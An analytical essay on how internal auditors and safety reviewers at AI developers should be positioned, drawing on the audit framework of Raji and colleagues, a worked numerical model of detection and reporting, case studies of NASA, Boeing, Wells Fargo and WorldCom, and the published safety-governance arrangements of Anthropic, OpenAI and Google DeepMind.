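Combined assurance keeps the checkers in their existing teams and coordinates their work. Schuett points out that without coordination, teams may duplicate one another's work while some risks get no attention. A simple remedy is a table with the company's main risks down one side and everyone who checks them across the top. At an AI developer, it might show that the safety researchers, the security team and an outside tester all try to get past the same filter, while nobody compares the safety claims in the published report with the test logs. The internal auditors could then rely on the existing tests of the filter and compare the report with the logs themselves.

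How independent the auditors remain depends on how they use other people's results. Auditors who repeat a sample of the filter tests before relying on the results save most of the effort and can still form their own opinion. If they copy the results into their report without checking them, the board receives the researchers' assessment of their own filter presented as the auditors' opinion.

Coordination can also hide disagreement. Suppose the outside tester thinks the filter is weak and the researchers think it is good enough. A board that receives a single agreed assessment may never learn that they disagreed, which is probably what it most needed to know.

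### Auditing built into AI development

In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), Raji, Smart and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google at the time, propose a way to audit AI systems from inside the company that builds them. The auditors are a dedicated team of employees who work alongside the product team before launch and check whether the system meets the company's declared ethical principles. This is internal audit in the loose sense, since it examines a product and the auditors present their findings to the product team and the company's leaders.

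Raji and colleagues illustrate the method with an imagined consulting firm that has two projects, a smile detector that triggers the camera in a photo booth and a tool that screens for child abuse. Each audit has five stages.

1. **Scoping.** The auditors establish what the system is for and whom it could harm. The product team supplies its requirements and confirms the principles it is working to. The auditors then write an ethical review of the intended use and an assessment of its social impact, with hardly any contact with the system itself. A bad smile detector mostly annoys or excludes customers, while a bad screening tool could contribute to a child's death or break up a family.

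2. **Mapping.** The auditors find out who built what and why. They list the people involved, map the system, read the existing documents and interview the engineers, looking for choices that the performance figures hide. For instance, an engineer who tunes the screening tool to raise fewer false alarms will usually miss more real cases, and that choice depends on the company's values. The auditors also begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a method from safety engineering for listing the ways a design could fail and what would follow.

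3. **Artifact collection.** The auditors work through a checklist of documents that the development process should have produced. These include a model card, which describes a model's performance and intended uses, and a datasheet, which describes where the data came from. If a document is missing, the auditors may be able to make the product team write it, or they can write it themselves.

4. **Testing.** The auditors try to make the system fail, starting with the failures that matter most. They might show the smile detector faces chosen to confuse it, or check whether the screening tool has learned to associate abuse with race or poverty. They then rate each risk by its likelihood and severity.

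5. **Reflection.** The auditors compare the results with the company's principles, and work with the engineers on a plan to fix the problems. The smile detector might need more varied training data and a screen that asks customers for permission. The company might cancel the screening tool. Finally, the auditors gather the documents into a history of the design and write a summary report.

Two of these steps leave the auditors reviewing their own work. An auditor who writes a missing document cannot then judge it impartially, and an auditor who helps plan a repair has a stake in its success. In a strict internal audit function, the profession's 12-month rule might keep that second auditor from giving assurance on the repaired system.

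Raji and colleagues accept that internal auditors share an interest with the organisation they audit, and warn that audits can become exercises in managing its reputation. Their main safeguard is a fixed procedure that leaves a trail of documents from every stage. They cite surveys on tax compliance in which a fixed and vetted method was among the most effective ways to make companies respect audit results. Such a procedure makes it harder to skip a test without leaving a visible gap in the file, but it can't make executives act on the results, and it does little to protect the auditors' jobs (by early 2021 Google had parted ways with two of the paper's authors, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell). Raji and colleagues also try out the method only on invented projects, so their paper explains how such audits could work but doesn't show that they do.

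### The case for integration

The best argument for integration is that reviewers can catch flaws early, when they are easier to fix. Suppose an AI developer is training a filter to block requests for help with biological weapons, and all the training examples are in English. A reviewer who attends the team's meetings could notice this on the day the team chooses the examples, when fixing it would take a few hours. An auditor who examines the filter after release might find the same flaw, but by then people would have been using the model for months, and the team would have to retrain and retest the filter. Raji and colleagues likewise complain that external audits usually take place after a system has harmed people.

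Another advantage of joining audit to the quality system is access to information. Outsiders often see only a model's outputs, while employees can examine its training data and unfinished versions. A separate internal audit function should have this access too, but its members have to know what to ask for. Someone who works with the team would know, for example, that it ran a second test and left the result out of its report.

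This kind of knowledge is hard to keep current away from technical work, particularly in AI, where methods change every few months. An auditor who left technical work two years ago may understand the company's safety framework well and still not notice that a test is out of date.

Integration also saves work. Reviewers can use the team's logs and tests instead of producing their own, and the engineers don't have to explain the system to new reviewers every quarter. Repairs should also go faster, because the person who found the flaw can discuss the fix with the people who will make it. Raji and colleagues add that insiders can recommend changes to the engineering process itself, so that the next system is easier to audit.

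### The case against integration

A reviewer who is useful to a team will soon be giving it advice. If the reviewer suggests adding other languages to the filter's training data and the team does so, the reviewer will partly be judging their own advice at the next review, which matters even if they are honest.

Shared assumptions are harder to deal with, because a reviewer can share the beliefs behind a control without having worked on it. For example, everyone in a research group might believe that a model cannot do a dangerous task if it fails the task under ordinary questioning. A reviewer from that group would check that the team asked the questions correctly and recorded the answers, and would then pass a test that an outsider might have rejected. Raji and colleagues recommend including independent experts and members of affected groups in the ethical review because developers cannot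 always see their own assumptions.

The quality system may miss problems that its standard doesn't cover, because its checks compare the work with that standard. Raji and colleagues point out that a power plant can meet its targets for reliable output while polluting the area around it. Similarly, a developer's quality checks could confirm that every test in the safety framework took place, even though the framework leaves out an important risk. Reviewers whose job is to check that work meets a standard have little reason to question the standard itself.

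Some problems never become formal findings. A reviewer mentions one over lunch, the engineer promises to fix it by Friday, and nobody writes it down. This is often the best outcome, because the problem goes away quickly and without a fight. But it also keeps the board from seeing patterns. Ten small problems in the same team, each settled this way, may be evidence that the team is under too much pressure or that its manager discourages testing.

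In the early 1980s Congress asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) why some nuclear plants under construction had serious quality problems and why it had taken so long to notice them. *Improving Quality and the Assurance of Quality in the Design and Construction*, written by NRC staff members Altman, Ankrum and Brach and published in 1984, blamed managers who could not control their projects, partly because they had too little experience of building nuclear plants. It found that both the utilities and the NRC had been slow to recognise the management failures behind individual defects, and that some information had been lost on its way from the working level to the top. It also found that the NRC had concentrated on "form and paper" at the expense of the quality of the finished work.

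Appendix B had been in force since 1970, so these companies already had to give their quality staff organisational freedom. Evidently, the information still did not reach the top. But Altman and colleagues drew their conclusions from case studies and did not compare different reporting arrangements, so their report can't show that a direct line from the quality staff to the board would have solved the problem. They thought quality assurance should be "a management tool, not a substitute for management", which suggests they would not have expected any arrangement of checkers to rescue a badly run project.

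### A worked example

An example with invented numbers makes the trade-off easier to see. Suppose a developer has 100 areas to check, such as individual safeguards or tests, 20 of them have a serious flaw, and the checkers never raise false alarms. The share of flaws that reaches the board is the chance that the checkers detect a flaw multiplied by the chance that they report it once detected, as in DeAngelo's definition of audit quality.

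| Arrangement | Flaws detected | Detected flaws reported | Flaws that reach the board | Chance of a flaw after a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate auditors | 50% | 90% | 45% | 12% |
| Embedded reviewers | 80% | 50% | 40% | 13% |
| Embedded reviewers with a protected route to the board | 80% | 90% | 72% | 7% |

The separate auditors detect 10 of the 20 flaws and report 9. The board receives clean reports on the other 91 areas, but 11 of them, or about 12%, are flawed. The embedded reviewers detect 16 flaws but report only 8, so 12 of the 92 areas with clean reports are flawed, or about 13%. With a protected route to the board, they would report 14.4 flaws on average, and the chance of a flaw after a clean report would fall to about 7%.

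The first two arrangements are so close that small changes reverse their order. Embedded reviewers do better than separate auditors when their advantage in detection is larger than their disadvantage in reporting:

(embedded detection ÷ separate detection) > (separate reporting ÷ embedded reporting)

Here the left side is 80 ÷ 50 = 1.6 and the right side is 90 ÷ 50 = 1.8, so the separate auditors bring more flaws to the board. The embedded reviewers would bring more if they reported 60% of what they detected, because 48% of flaws would then reach the board. They would also bring more if the separate auditors detected only 40% of flaws, because the separate auditors would then bring only 36% to the board.

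Separation is better where outsiders can detect nearly as much as insiders. This is probably true of much ordinary accounting, where the rules are well known and records look similar across companies. Insiders are likely to have a larger advantage in detecting safety problems in new AI models, which favours embedded reviewers as long as they report a reasonable share of what they find.

The share of areas with flaws does not affect which arrangement is best, but it does affect how much a clean report should reassure the board. If half of all areas had a serious flaw, the chances in the last column would be about 35%, 38% and 22%. Even with the protected route, more than one clean report in five would be wrong.

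These figures assume that every unreported flaw stays in place, which is unfair to the embedded reviewers. Of the 16 flaws they detect, 8 never reach the board, but the engineers may repair some of those anyway. If the engineers repair one of the eight, the chance of a flaw after a clean report falls to about 12%, the same as with separate auditors. If they repair half, it falls to about 9%. So a company with embedded reviewers could have safer products but a less informed board. Which matters more depends on how far one trusts the engineers to repair flaws that nobody above them knows about. They have the least incentive to repair flaws that would delay a release.

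The 80% detection rate also doesn't show which flaws the embedded reviewers miss. Suppose 16 of the 20 flaws are ordinary mistakes and 4 come from an assumption the whole team shares. The reviewers could detect all 16 mistakes and none of the other four flaws, and still score 80%. A protected route to the board would not help with those four. Separate auditors who detect only half of all flaws might well catch two of them.

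This is an argument for having both groups. If separate auditors and embedded reviewers both check the work, and their misses are unrelated, at least one group reports a given flaw 67% of the time (1 − 0.55 × 0.60). The chance that a flaw exists after two clean reports is about 8%, nearly as low as with the protected route. If the embedded reviewers report only flaws that the auditors also report, the reporting rate stays at 45% and the company has paid twice for the same information. Combined assurance is most valuable when the checkers miss different things because they differ in training and outlook.

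### Can detection and reporting be set separately?

The protected route has the best result in the table because it raises reporting from 50% to 90% and leaves detection at 80%. In practice, the change in reporting will probably affect detection too, because engineers may talk less freely to a reviewer who can report directly to the board. They might move difficult conversations to meetings the reviewer doesn't attend.

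If reporting reaches 90%, detection could fall from 80% to just above 50% and the protected route would still get more flaws to the board than separate auditors, who get 45% there. But reporting may not reach 90%. The auditors in Norman and colleagues' experiment felt threatened by reporting bad news to the audit committee, and a reviewer who works beside the engineers every day has more to lose. If detection fell to 65% and reporting rose only to 70%, about 46% of flaws would reach the board, barely more than with separate auditors.

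The two can also rise together, because reviewers may look harder and engineers may prepare more carefully when a review has consequences. Abbott and colleagues found that auditors needed both competence and independence, which is consistent with this, though they did not study embedded reviewers.

One way to weaken the link is to separate where reviewers work from who employs them. The NRC's resident inspectors work at a nuclear plant, but the commission employs them. Altman and colleagues called resident inspectors the foundation of the NRC's inspection programme and recommended relying on them more heavily. An inspector who is at the plant every day learns how it works and hears what people are worried about. The inspector could still grow too friendly with the staff, but has no financial reason to stay quiet, because the plant's managers have no say over the inspector's salary. An AI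 developer could do something similar by seating internal auditors with the safety teams, though the auditors and the engineers would still have the same employer.

Another way is to give detection and reporting to different people. Embedded reviewers would log every serious problem before discussing a repair with the engineers, and separate auditors would read the log and decide what the board needs to see. If the auditors passed on 90% of what the reviewers detected, the result would be the 72% in the table. The laboratory rules already require part of this, since the quality assurance unit must keep signed records of the problems it finds and the action taken. The weak point is informal talks between reviewers and engineers, because a reviewer who wants to avoid conflict can leave a problem out of the log as easily as out of a report. The auditors could test for this by re-examining a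 few areas where no problems were logged, or by planting a known flaw and checking whether the reviewers log it.

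## What happened in other industries when checkers depended on those they checked?

Official investigations of NASA, Boeing, Wells Fargo and WorldCom describe what checkers knew, whom they told and who controlled their pay. The investigators could read internal emails and question staff at length, which few academic researchers can do. NASA's safety staff and Boeing's in-house certifiers worked close to the people they checked and depended on them for money or careers. Wells Fargo's chief auditor reported directly to the board, as the audit profession asks, but the board still did not get the information it needed. WorldCom's head of internal audit exposed a fraud directed by the executive she worked under.

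### NASA: safety staff on the programme's budget

On 1 February 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke apart on its way back to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and hit the wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) blames NASA's structure and culture as much as the foam.

NASA had safety offices at its headquarters and its space centres, but the centres' safety staff depended largely on the shuttle programme for funding. The programme decided how much safety work it needed and bought that work from the centres. Managers who found the safety staff troublesome could in principle have bought less of their time the following year, and the staff would have known this without being told.

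At the Johnson Space Center in Houston, one official held four roles across the centre, the shuttle programme and headquarters. The official ran a safety review for headquarters before each launch and also advised the programme on safety, so the review partly assessed the official's own work. The investigators called the position "a single point of failure", an engineering term for a part whose failure makes the whole system fail.

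The programme also controlled waivers of its own technical rules. NASA had granted waivers for 3,233 of the 4,222 listed items whose failure would destroy the shuttle and its crew, and more than a third of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years. The programme had cut its mandatory inspections by more than half, partly to match ISO 9001.

Foam had struck shuttles throughout the programme's 22 years, and managers had come to treat the strikes as a maintenance problem. After a strike two shuttle flights before Columbia's last, they kept flying without a good explanation. While Columbia was in orbit, the head of its mission management team looked up the reasoning for that decision and called it "lousy" in an email.

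Engineers assessing the damage asked for pictures of the shuttle. Managers refused, so the engineers had to prove there was a danger without the images that might have shown it. The foam was 400 times larger than the debris their computer model was designed for. Their briefing took 40 minutes at a lower level but was cut to three minutes for the managers in charge. Emails from other worried engineers never reached those managers.

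Safety staff took part in the damage assessment, the group that evaluated technical problems and the mission managers' meetings, but said little in any of them. The investigators attributed this to a lack of expertise and resources independent of the programme. Safety staff who could not run their own analysis had to approve the engineers' work or argue with people who knew more. In DeAngelo's terms, their dependence on the programme had made them less likely both to detect a flaw and to report it.

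NASA had been warned repeatedly that its safety staff were not independent enough of the programmes they checked. After the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986, a presidential commission recommended a safety office that was independent of the programmes and had direct authority over safety work. NASA created the office but did not give its head that authority, and left much of the safety funding with the programmes and centres. In 1990 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, warned that the centres' safety offices got most of their funds from the activities they oversaw. NASA did not centralise the funding, and a review in 1999 again found that the safety organisation was not independent enough.

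The Columbia investigators recommended that NASA's headquarters safety office have its own budget and direct authority over the shuttle's safety staff. They also recommended a new technical authority, funded by headquarters and with no responsibility for cost or schedule. It would set the technical standards, decide what counts as an anomaly, verify that each shuttle was ready for launch, and be the only body that could grant waivers. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," said Stephen Turcotte, one of the investigators, as quoted by Warwick in Flight International.

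This technical authority would make decisions that someone else would have to audit, so it would not be an internal audit function. The investigators took the idea partly from the US Navy's nuclear reactor programme, where the people who own the technical requirements are separate from those who manage cost and schedule. They thought it important that the Navy had not relied only on an independent office to monitor safety. Such an office can object to a waiver, but the programme can still grant it.

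The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wanted a detailed plan for these reforms before the shuttle flew again, and annual reports to Congress on how NASA was carrying them out. In its own follow-up, NASA listed its safety and engineering organisations' lack of authority and independence among the problems to address. It later gave technical authority to engineers outside the programmes' chain of command, although it changed the details of this arrangement before the shuttle retired in 2011.

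The shuttle flew 22 more missions without another fatal accident. It had previously lost two crews in 113 flights, and at that rate it would have completed 22 flights safely about two-thirds of the time. The later record is therefore weak evidence of whether the reforms worked.

### Boeing: employees who act for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegates part of its work to employees of the manufacturers it regulates. At Boeing, more than 1,000 such employees, called unit members, inspect parts, witness tests and approve designs on the FAA's behalf. When they do this work, the law treats them as separate from Boeing and requires them to act independently of it. But Boeing pays them and decides whether to promote them.

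After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, Congress ordered an expert review of the arrangement. The panel's report, the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review* (February 2024), draws on seven surveys, more than 250 interviews and over 4,000 pages of company documents. Congress had not asked the panel to investigate the crashes, so the report cannot show whether pressure on unit members contributed to them.

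Boeing had already reorganised by then. In 2021 it separated the administration of the unit from the design engineers and business units, and in 2022 it created an ombudsperson programme to advise unit members on their concerns. The panel thought the reorganisation had reduced opportunities for interference and retaliation, but that Boeing could still retaliate through salaries and the rankings that determine who is furloughed first. Unit members also described subtler consequences of raising concerns, such as a change in a manager's behaviour or a new assignment they had not asked for.

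Part of the reorganisation had not been carried out in practice. Some engineers in the unit had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones, and the written procedures that the panel reviewed still described the old structure. The company supervisor who influenced an engineer's pay and career also took part in Boeing's annual review of that engineer's work for the FAA.

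The panel did not publish figures on how many unit members felt pressure, so its report shows how pressure could reach them but not how common it was. When the panel asked Boeing for data on whether the reforms were working, the company supplied none, and the panel concluded that Boeing wasn't actively monitoring the reforms. Some employees mentioned that Boeing's lawyers had briefed them before their interviews, which may have made them more guarded.

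Boeing also had an internal reporting portal, but employees doubted that it would keep them anonymous and preferred to tell their managers. Managers did not consistently enter these reports into the company's safety system, so a problem could go unrecorded, as it does when someone repairs it informally. The manager who investigated a report might also supervise the person who made it.

The separation itself hindered communication. Unit members and other engineers told the panel that they hesitated to discuss compliance with each other, and some regarded a heated discussion as interference. In some parts of the company, engineers could not exchange information openly with unit members during the design phase, which the panel thought might be hampering the work. This is some evidence that protecting a checker's reports can make it harder for the checker to get information.

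FAA managers could still overrule unit members who resisted pressure at Boeing. FAA staff described cases in which their managers had made agreements with Boeing that overruled unit members and the FAA's oversight team without consulting them. The panel also heard that FAA staff had asked unit members for information on matters outside the members' delegated work, such as how Boeing managed its suppliers.

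The panel made 53 recommendations, and the FAA agreed with all of them in September 2024, according to the FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024). Forty-four were for Boeing alone. The FAA's administrator had cut the deadline for Boeing's plan from six months to 90 days, according to remarks that Senator Cantwell's office (2024) published for a hearing that April. The remarks also included a complaint that interference was still occurring.

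The panel's recommendations on pay and careers were cautious. It asked Boeing and the FAA to consider whether the engineers would be better protected if managers from outside the unit had no part in the annual check. None of its 53 recommendations would make the unit's members FAA employees, whereas resident inspectors at nuclear plants work for their regulator.

### Wells Fargo: a chief auditor with a direct line to the board

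Under pressure to meet sales goals, thousands of Wells Fargo employees cheated to raise their figures, including by opening millions of accounts without customers' permission. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, later brought a case against David Julian, Wells Fargo's chief auditor, and Paul McLinko, the executive who oversaw audits of the branch network.

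The bank paid Julian more than $12 million between 2012 and 2016, and McLinko nearly $3 million. Julian reported to the chair of the board's audit committee and regularly presented to directors, while McLinko reported to Julian. These formal reporting lines were close to what the Institute of Internal Auditors recommends, but the OCC's *Final Decision of the Comptroller of the Currency* (2025) found that both men had recklessly failed to do their jobs.

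McLinko and Julian could both tell something was wrong without an audit. In January 2013, McLinko received an email reporting that the bank's head of investigations considered sales misconduct his biggest concern and blamed much of it on sales goals. A report that August counted 822 cases in one quarter. In October, both men received the Los Angeles Times article that exposed the problem, and Julian raised the risk at a management committee.

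However, none of their audits in 2014 covered the opening of accounts in branches, where the misconduct was happening. The bank planned an audit for 2015 that would have covered sales practices in branches, but in October McLinko approved removing sales practices from it. A decision about the audit plan can prevent a finding, because auditors never have to report the failure of a control they did not test.

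The board's audit committee heard in July 2015 that the audit would focus on account opening and sales practices. It heard the same in November 2015 and February 2016, by which time the statement was false. Julian testified that he learned only in March 2016 that the audit had changed. Later reports to the committee mentioned account opening but left out sales practices, without explaining the change.

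In May 2015, after the city of Los Angeles sued the bank, Julian told the board's risk committee that auditors had found no systemic problems. The directors could learn very little from this, because the 2014 audits had not covered account opening in branches. In their annual assessments for 2013 to 2015, the auditors also praised the risk management and culture of the division that ran the branches.

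Only McLinko was found to have lost his independence. He wanted the business to see the auditors as "more of a partner", and he promised two of its executives that the reports to the board's committees would hold no surprises for them. He told one of them, the division's risk officer, what he had discussed with regulators. She also edited a draft audit report, and her changes were included in the final version. Auditors normally let the people they audit correct factual errors, but the bank examiners objected that McLinko had let the business change findings and conclusions.

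Julian also had an unusual chance to influence executives' pay. He sat, without a vote, on a committee that recommended smaller bonuses for executives who managed risk badly. In 2016 he knew of adverse findings by the regulator, an outside consultant and his own auditors. The only evidence that he raised them with the committee is his own general testimony that he challenged conclusions. The committee recommended reducing the risk officer's incentive pay by 4%, or $9,100.

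Both men argued that the board already knew about the misconduct from other people, and that repeating it would have buried more useful information. This argument has some force, since the directors could read about the misconduct in the newspapers. But the auditors' job was to provide evidence about whether the controls against cheating worked, and the board needed more than knowledge of the cheating to judge that. The comptroller replied that the auditors needed to repeat the information because the problem had persisted.

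Both also relied on experts who said they had met professional standards. The comptroller considered the Institute's standards relevant, but only as a baseline for auditors at a large bank. Julian had accepted in sworn testimony in 2018 that a competent auditor who knew what he knew would have checked controls that could have prevented the misconduct. He later said in American Banker's *David Julian, ex-Wells Fargo exec who battled OCC, sounds off* that he had spoken with "the benefit of hindsight".

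In January 2025 the comptroller ordered Julian to pay $7 million and McLinko $1.5 million. Both appealed to a federal court. That April the OCC (2025) settled with them for $100,000 and $50,000, about 1% and 3% of the original penalties. The settlements also require both to ensure that any future audits they do for a bank are independent or objective, according to Reg Report's *Pair of Wells Fargo auditors reaches settlement with regulator over phony sales* (2025).

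The case settled before the appeal court ruled on the findings, so they remain those of the agency that brought the case. The small penalties raise some doubt about how well the case would have held up, though much of the evidence consists of the men's own emails and testimony. In May 2017, after the bank had removed the sales goals that had driven the misconduct, Julian told the board for the first time that the bank's management of sales risks was weak.

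### WorldCom: a weak position and a route around the boss

Cynthia Cooper was the head of internal audit at WorldCom, a large American telephone company. She reported day to day to the chief financial officer, Scott Sullivan, an arrangement the profession warns against when auditors examine a finance department. Her department also reported functionally to the board's audit committee, according to AuditBoard, which sells audit software.

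WorldCom fraudulently inflated its profits by recording ordinary costs, the fees it paid to use other companies' networks, as purchases of assets. A $100 million fee should reduce that year's profit by $100 million, but if the company records it as the purchase of an asset that will last ten years, that year's profit falls by only $10 million.

Cooper had planned an audit of capital spending for the third quarter of 2002 but brought it forward to May. According to a revised statement WorldCom gave the SEC, the US regulator of listed companies, she found questionable transfers from 2001 and early 2002 and discussed them with Sullivan and with David Myers, the controller. Sullivan asked her to delay the audit. She took the matter to Max Bobbitt, the director who chaired the audit committee.

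WorldCom fired Sullivan on 25 June, as Pham and Healey (2002) reported in the Los Angeles Times. The SEC was then accusing the company of hiding $3.8 billion in expenses, and it later put the overstatement of income at $9 billion or more.

Without a route to the audit committee, Cooper could have dropped the matter or gone outside the company, probably with serious personal consequences. Because she had that route, she could take the evidence to directors who had power over Sullivan, without his permission. His authority over her could not stop them from demanding an explanation from him and comparing it with the company's records.

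Cooper was also fortunate that WorldCom had appointed KPMG as its external auditor on 16 May 2002, just as her investigation was beginning. KPMG had not approved the earlier accounts, so it had no past opinion to defend, and the audit committee could turn to accountants who did not work for Sullivan.

WorldCom was only a partial success for internal audit, because the transfers began in 2001 and the auditors did not find them until the following year. Auditors who work under a finance chief have an obvious reason to spend their time on something other than the accounts. Whether or not that happened at WorldCom, being able to report to the board helps only after auditors have examined the right records.

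WorldCom said later in 2002 that it was doubling its internal audit staff and appointing independent directors, according to the Los Angeles Times (2002). Richard Breeden, the company's court-appointed monitor, called for reforms to the audit committee. *Report of Richard C. Breeden* recommended required resources for the committee and an annual review of the chief financial officer.

### What the cases have in common

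Julian had a better position in the organisation chart than Cooper, but Cooper got the better result. Reporting lines still matter, because Cooper needed hers. A line to the board lets an auditor take a problem there, but whether the auditor does so depends partly on character and partly on having something definite to report. Cooper had transfers that someone could trace in the accounts, while Julian had other departments' reports of misconduct but no audit of his own that had tested the controls in branches.

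A false accounting entry is hard to explain away once a director has seen it. NASA's engineers had only a judgement that the foam might have seriously damaged the shuttle Columbia, and managers could answer it with a different judgement. Many safety findings at AI developers are similar, since a test can provide evidence that a model is dangerous without proving it. Much then depends on who has the burden of proof. NASA's managers required proof of danger, while the Columbia investigators thought the programme should have had to prove that the shuttle was safe.

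Checkers at NASA and Boeing could be dependent without anyone threatening them. NASA's safety staff lacked the means to do their own analysis, and Boeing's unit members knew who decided their pay. The Columbia investigators' remedy addressed dependence more directly than Boeing's did. They wanted to move both the money and the right to grant exceptions out of the programme, whereas Boeing changed its organisation chart but kept control of salaries.

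These cases don't give a failure rate, because investigators studied these organisations after something had gone badly wrong. Companies where dependent checkers spoke up and managers listened are rarely the subject of a long published inquiry. If nine in ten organisations had checkers who depend on the people they check, about nine in ten disasters would happen at such organisations even if dependence made no difference. To measure the effect of dependence, we would also need to know how often organisations with dependent checkers and those with independent checkers avoid disaster.

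The Columbia investigators compared US Air Force rocket launches with commercial ones. The Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit research centre with no stake in cost or schedule, independently checked the Air Force launches, and 2.9% of them failed, against 14.6% of commercial launches. The investigators gave the checks much of the credit. But the Air Force and commercial customers may have used different rockets and accepted different risks, so the gap probably overstates what independent checking achieved.

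Hindsight is another problem. Investigators know which warning turned out to matter, but NASA's safety staff had thousands of listed hazards to consider and no way of knowing that foam would be the one to destroy a shuttle. The General Accounting Office's 1990 warning is more convincing because its auditors identified the safety offices' dependence on programme money 13 years before Columbia broke apart.

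## Where do safety teams sit inside AI developers, and who can overrule them?

Safety teams at the leading AI developers are part of management. They test models, build safeguards and advise on releases, and executives decide whether to take the advice. Companies differ in how much power the board has to step in and how much it is told before a decision.

### Anthropic

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes a risk report every three to six months under its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Its own specialists assess the risks and write a draft, and other employees check it for weak methods and missing evidence. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then receive the draft and comments. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead with the plans that depend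 on it.

The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally receive the report and the internal comments after that decision. The trust is a separate body that Anthropic set up to elect a majority of its directors, and its trustees have no financial interest in the company. The comments let directors read objections that the chief executive may have rejected, but by then the directors would have to reverse a decision, which is harder than influencing one.

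The board and the Trust must approve the report themselves if "marginal risk" plays a major role in the case for going ahead. This is the argument that a dangerous model adds little danger because other companies' models already pose similar risks. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, treats this approval requirement as a special case rather than the normal procedure. The policy doesn't say who judges whether the argument plays a major role. If the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer do, they partly decide whether they need the board's approval.

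Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions about models, ensures the policy has enough resources, interprets unclear wording in it, proposes changes to it, and receives reports that colleagues have broken it. An official at NASA's Johnson Space Center held a similar mix of roles before the loss of the shuttle Columbia. Anthropic has somewhat reduced the problem of combining these roles. Employees can take a report to an executive who does not answer to the officer, a director receives any report about the officer's conduct, and the board gets a quarterly update on all reports.

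Anthropic also has an Alignment Stress-Testing team, which looks for flaws in the company's alignment methods and in its arguments about risk. Under the July 2026 version of the policy, at least 200 employees must be able to read each risk report without redactions. Before that, all staff with ordinary clearance had this access, but they now get a version with minimal redactions. Giving at least 200 people full access makes it harder for the company to mislead the public, even though they all work there.

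Two further checks are closer to an audit. Anthropic promises to regularly review how it carries out the policy and to hire an outside reviewer about once a year. The outside reviewer checks whether the company followed its procedures, not whether the results were good. The reviewer could therefore confirm that specialists wrote a report, colleagues commented on it and the chief executive signed it, without noticing that a test was badly designed.

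In October 2024, Anthropic reported that its first review of this kind had found one set of evaluations finished three days late and some basic techniques left out of others, according to the company's history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026). The omissions are more serious than the delay, because a model may look less capable than it is if testers don't use the best methods of getting it to perform. Anthropic concluded that all the lapses posed minimal risk. This may well be right, but the company was judging its own mistakes, and an internal auditor would have checked that conclusion before it reached the board.

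### OpenAI

At OpenAI, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs before release. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership can approve or reject these recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decisions. The committee can delay a release until the company has resolved the committee's safety concerns, according to an update for the Paris AI summit (OpenAI, 2025). But the directors on the committee depend on others for information, and the people who know most about the safeguards can only advise.

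It is unclear how many decisions reach the Safety Advisory Group or the committee. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) states that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and again before public release. It adds that the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the group and overseen by the committee. The wording may just be loose, but read literally, it would allow some decisions about powerful models to bypass both bodies. An internal auditor could find out by listing the year's decisions and checking which ones each body had seen.

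A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. Legal and compliance staff, who are second-line and therefore part of management, review whether the risk management teams follow the framework. At least once a year, the company assesses whether the framework is still adequate. Significant changes go to the Safety and Security Committee and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, which oversees these risks for EU purposes.

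In July 2026, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that the company's safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the vice-president of research, whose job was expanded to include safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left, and Saachi Jain took over as interim head. This was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (2026).

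A month later the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness, the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied it, and a spokesperson told Constantin (2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*) that the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. By either account, someone who tests whether a model could help make a biological weapon is now two or three steps below an executive who also runs research. The auditing profession would consider it a conflict of interest for an auditor to report to that executive while checking the research teams' work.

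The table compares Anthropic, based on its Responsible Scaling Policy, with OpenAI, based on the two frameworks and the 2025 update.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests models and assesses the risk? | In-house specialists, with some outside testers | In-house safety teams, with some outside testers |
| Who decides? | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The company's leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group |
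| Who else can stop a release? | The board and the Trust, if the case relies heavily on marginal risk | The board's Safety and Security Committee, which can delay it |
| Who reaches the board directly? | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer; any employee with a complaint about that officer | The *Frontier Governance Framework* gives no safety employee a reporting line to the board |
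| Does internal audit cover AI safety? | The policy mentions no internal audit function | The *Frontier Governance Framework* mentions no internal audit function |

The third row covers only the powers these documents state explicitly. In practice, a board that can replace the chief executive can also stop any release it learns about in time.

### Google DeepMind and the other developers

At Google DeepMind, a group outside the model's development team does part of the testing before a release, in what the company calls assurance evaluations. The group tells the developers its general findings but withholds the prompts so that nobody can train the model to pass. The results go to internal review councils that advise on or approve releases.

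The arrangement resembles the quality assurance units at US drug-safety laboratories. Holding back the prompts also keeps developers from preparing for them, which a reporting line can't do. If the developers had seen the prompts, even a completely independent tester would be measuring how well they had prepared.

Microsoft is the exception on internal audit. Its 2025 framework places frontier model work under ordinary corporate governance, including independent internal audit and board oversight. Outsiders can't tell from this whether the auditors have ever examined a test for dangerous capabilities. Still, a large listed company with internal auditors only needs to add AI safety to the audit plan and find people who understand it. Meta's and Amazon's 2025 frameworks both leave release decisions to senior leaders.

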